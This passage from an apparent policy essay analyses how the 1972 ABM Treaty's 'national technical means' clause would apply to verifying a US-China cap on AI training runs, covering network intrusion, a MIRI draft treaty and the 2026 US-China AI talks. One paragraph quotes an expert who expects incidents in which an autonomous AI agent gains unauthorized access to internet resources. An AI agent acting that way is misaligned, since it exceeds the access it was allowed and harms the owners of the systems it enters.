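The answer for the recruited engineer is the same in every column because a human agent is not a technical means. The pool of potential recruits would be large. Baker and colleagues counted 1,254 named contributors in Google DeepMind's paper on its Gemini model, and such lists leave out other staff who might notice a violation.

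Remote access that only copies compute logs is disputed on the territorial reading because nobody in 1972 decided whether a state can enter another's territory through a network. It is also disputed under general law, because governments disagree about whether a harmless intrusion violates sovereignty.

The purpose reading excludes an intrusion even if its purpose is to verify a treaty. Russia likewise did not treat a good purpose as enough when it opposed using intercepted communications in the test ban talks. The officer's best reply is that compute logs, like telemetry, are machine measurements, though unlike telemetry they have not left the site.

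Leaving software behind strengthens the territorial argument for exclusion, because the program stays in China, as a buried receiver would. If the software does no harm, its legality under general international law is as disputed as that of copying alone.

It is harder to be sure that such a program will stay harmless, though. *Shades of grey*, a paper on cyber intelligence from the research project EU Cyber Direct, separates espionage that informs political decisions from covert operations led by intelligence services. A program that copies logs belongs in the first category when the officer installs it, but the laboratory's security team cannot know what the program's owner will use it for later.

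The last row is the easiest of the intrusive ones to judge, because someone has to enter the building to fit a device. The "probably" in the open column reflects the minority of Tallinn Manual experts who regarded espionage as an exception to sovereignty. Every reading would allow the same device if China consented. Baker and colleagues propose several such devices, including meters that record how much power the chips draw, so that inspectors can check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing.

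### What decides the disputed cells

The territorial reading allows both kinds of remote access if entry requires a person or object to cross the border. It excludes both if controlling a machine on the other side counts as entry.

Under the territorial reading, an intrusion can count as an entry even when nothing stays behind, just as the U-2 flights were trespass even when they left nothing in the Soviet Union. A government that wants a compromise, in which a state may read the logs but not leave a program, would have to write it into the agreement.

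"Consistent with" could mean that a method passes unless a generally recognized principle rules it out, or that a state needs a positive right to use it. Most methods in the top half of the table pass under either reading. The Outer Space Treaty gives states such a right for satellites, a host country can consent to a listening station, and the high seas are open to all states, although tapping a cable is a less obvious use of that freedom than operating a listening ship.

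The difference therefore matters mainly for remote access. In that case the question is again whether the officer was acting in China, because official acts in China need permission under either meaning.

If intrusive software is not a "technical means", both rows on remote access change to "not covered" in every column. The clause would then neither restrict nor protect the American officer, as with the recruited engineer. Many officials on both sides might prefer that result, since they would not have to defend or renounce the practice.

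Current writing on AI makes the term harder to define. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, describes the national technical means of the early 1970s as satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and "intelligence-gathering". This is much too broad for 1972, because overflight photography of the other side's territory was the Soviet example of espionage, and "intelligence-gathering" would include human agents. A negotiator who relied on this description would wrongly think the old clause accepted these methods.

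When governments disagreed about what international law allowed, the 1972 treaty left each to apply its own reading. For satellites, this favoured the state doing the watching, because the other side could stop it only by attacking or jamming a spacecraft. On a network, it favours the state being watched, which can remove the monitoring program from its own computers. An American official who thinks remote access is lawful would therefore need a judge much more than his predecessors did in 1972, while a Chinese official who thinks it unlawful could manage without one.

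### A draft treaty that counts "cyber" as NTM

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for those above 10²².

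Article X keeps the 1972 condition word for word. It also keeps the duty not to interfere with national technical means (NTM) and the ban on deliberate concealment. The commentary traces this language to the ABM Treaty and quotes the duties to use NTM and not to interfere with them, but does not discuss what the condition excludes.

Unlike the ABM Treaty, the draft defines NTM. Article II includes "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery" and "other remote-sensing capabilities" that parties use for verification consistent with the agreement. The narrower description in the commentary on Article X mentions satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing, but not "cyber". The drafters may have been giving examples, but a lawyer for either side could base an argument on the difference.

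The word "cyber" makes it hard to argue that software can never be a technical means, but it does not make intrusion lawful, because the international-law condition still applies. "Aerial" is on the same list, and it does not give a state permission to fly a spy plane over Beijing. Likewise, "cyber" identifies a kind of equipment but does not specify where or how a state may use it. The phrase "other remote-sensing capabilities" also suggests that everything on the list observes from a distance, which logging in to a laboratory's server arguably does not.

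The draft's inspection rules are probably the best argument against intrusion. Under Article IV, inspectors who review a training run may not take data or storage devices out of the facility. The international staff get supervised access to code and data, with "protections against duplication or unauthorized disclosure". An officer who copied the same material remotely from Maryland would be taking what an invited inspector may not remove. Such copying is difficult to describe as verification "consistent with this Agreement", unless the restriction binds only the inspectors.

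The ban on concealment supports the opposite reading. The ABM Treaty exempted current construction practices from its ban, but the draft has no exemption. If "cyber" includes intrusion, a laboratory that encrypts its logs could be impeding another party's technical means. The drafters evidently did not intend to punish good security, since they ask the treaty's own technical body to maintain "robust security practices". They describe the text as an illustration for governments to negotiate and experts to review, and the ban on concealment is one of the provisions that need review.

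Disputes would go to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. A party accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council can then demand more monitoring or call for sanctions, but it acts only by consensus. China could block a finding that it had hidden a training run, and the United States could block one that its intrusion was unlawful. Either could also veto a surprise inspection of its own territory.

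Article XI borrows much of its procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention encourages parties to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the draft does not include that option. For the two most powerful parties, the condition would therefore be about as enforceable as it was in 1972.

The recruited engineer, however, might do better under this draft than under the 1972 clause. The draft forbids governments to imprison or otherwise punish people who, in good faith, give "the coalition or a Party" credible information about violations, and it offers them asylum. This would protect an engineer who told American officials about a secret training run, but probably not one who had been selling them the laboratory's methods for years, though the same person could do both. Scher and colleagues consider paying whistleblowers, but acknowledge that other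 governments may see this as paying citizens to betray their countries.

As a last resort, Article XII would let parties sabotage AI development by cyber operations or destroy AI hardware by force. Other parties would promise not to treat such measured action as a provocation. The draft therefore covers sabotage of a laboratory's computers more clearly than it covers reading data from them. Allowing sabotage also makes any hidden program more alarming, because the laboratory's government could not tell whether it was a verification tool or preparation for an attack.

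### Five ways to write the clause

Keeping the 1972 wording is easiest to negotiate. Intelligence agencies in both countries would gain, because each government could sign without admitting or giving up anything it does. The laboratories would lose most, since they could not tell whether a routine security improvement counted as concealment. Governments outside the agreement would also have to guess what the United States and China considered lawful. In 1972 this vagueness did little harm because both sides could see most of what mattered by satellite. No single lawful method is likely to reveal as much about compliance with a cap on AI training.

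Adding the CTBT words, "including that of respect for the sovereignty of States", would mostly benefit China, which could point to its 2021 position that no state may access another's networks without permission. Britain could hardly promise to respect sovereignty and then argue that it has no independent force under that agreement. The United States could repeat its view from the 1990s that the words create no new constraint, and go on studying when an intrusion violates sovereignty. The addition would therefore strengthen the case for "excluded" in both rows on remote access without settling either.

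A closed list of permitted means would settle far more. It might include satellites, interception from outside the other state's territory, and devices that both sides have approved. Laboratories and governments with weaker intelligence agencies would benefit, because they would know exactly what they had to tolerate. Intelligence agencies would lose protection for any secret method they were unwilling to disclose. The list would also become outdated, as one written in 1972 would have. The 2025 draft addresses this by letting its technical body propose new technical definitions, which the United States or China can veto.

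Whether a method goes on the list should depend partly on what else it reveals. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a study of technology and arms control, explains that the information a state needs to check compliance with an agreement can also give it a military advantage. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach if it also improves espionage. Network intrusion does badly on this test because it can expose the model as well as the logs.

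War on the Rocks describes an arrangement that would reveal less. A jointly run secretariat would receive narrowly specified records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for managed access when the evidence suggested a violation. Neither government would have to tolerate an intruder, but both would have to trust the secretariat's staff and agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach.

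Expressly preserving current practices would revive the sentence that Nixon told his negotiators not to use. This would be a bad idea for networks, because each government would be accepting every intrusion the other already had under way, including those it had not discovered. The state with the most access on the day of signature would gain at the others' expense. An agency with a few months' notice would also have good reason to get into as many laboratories as possible before that day.

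The phrase is more useful in defence. The ABM Treaty let the parties keep their current ways of building weapons, and an AI agreement could let laboratories keep and improve their current ways of securing computers. This would give laboratories the certainty they lack under the other versions. But good security also hides violations, so the exemption would work best if laboratories also had to hand over records.

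The effect of omitting the condition depends on what remains. General international law binds the parties whether or not the agreement mentions it, so an unlawful intrusion would still be unlawful. But if the drafters kept the duty not to interfere, it would no longer be limited to lawful means. China might then have promised not to interfere with any American equipment that was checking the cap, including a spy plane over its territory or, if software counts, a program in its laboratory. This would benefit the state with the greatest reach at the expense of the state under observation, so neither government would be likely to accept it from the other. If the drafters dropped the whole article, satellites would lose the explicit protection that made the clause worth having in 1972.

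The best of these choices is the closed list, combined with an express right to improve computer security. The drafters could keep the 1972 condition to govern how parties use the listed means. Network intrusion, like human spying, would then fall outside the agreement, and its lawfulness would depend on general international law. Neither government would have to admit to it or renounce it, and neither could demand that the other not interfere with it. An American official who objected that this protects only the methods that reveal least would have a reason to bargain for good records and approved devices, which intrusion could not reliably replace.

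### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in late September 2026 to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry described the subject of the talks as AI's "risks and benefits" and expected another round in November. Public reports up to 21 November do not show that the talks have addressed verification.

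Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the United States and China were more likely to set up a system for notifying each other of AI incidents than to agree on comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent that gained unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents.

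If the channel works as Triolo expects, it could make verification by intrusion awkward. The two governments would be warning each other about unauthorized access by AI agents while their intelligence officers might be deliberately seeking the same access. A government that found an intruder in a laboratory's network could use the channel to ask whose it was. The other government would then have to admit to the operation, deny it or refuse to answer, a choice it does not face when it observes by satellite.

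In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a slightly wider agenda. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. These exchanges could later help negotiators, because a limit on models needs agreed ways to measure them, but they give neither side the right to check what the other reports.

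The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua reported that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, Global Times, 2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that he opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not explain what they are, so it is weak evidence of a new commitment.

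Bessent gave the most specific result the next day, when he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One side might want to verify this promise, but national technical means would be of little use, since no satellite can show whether a person approved a strike. A cap on training would be easier to check, but there is no sign that the two governments have discussed one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
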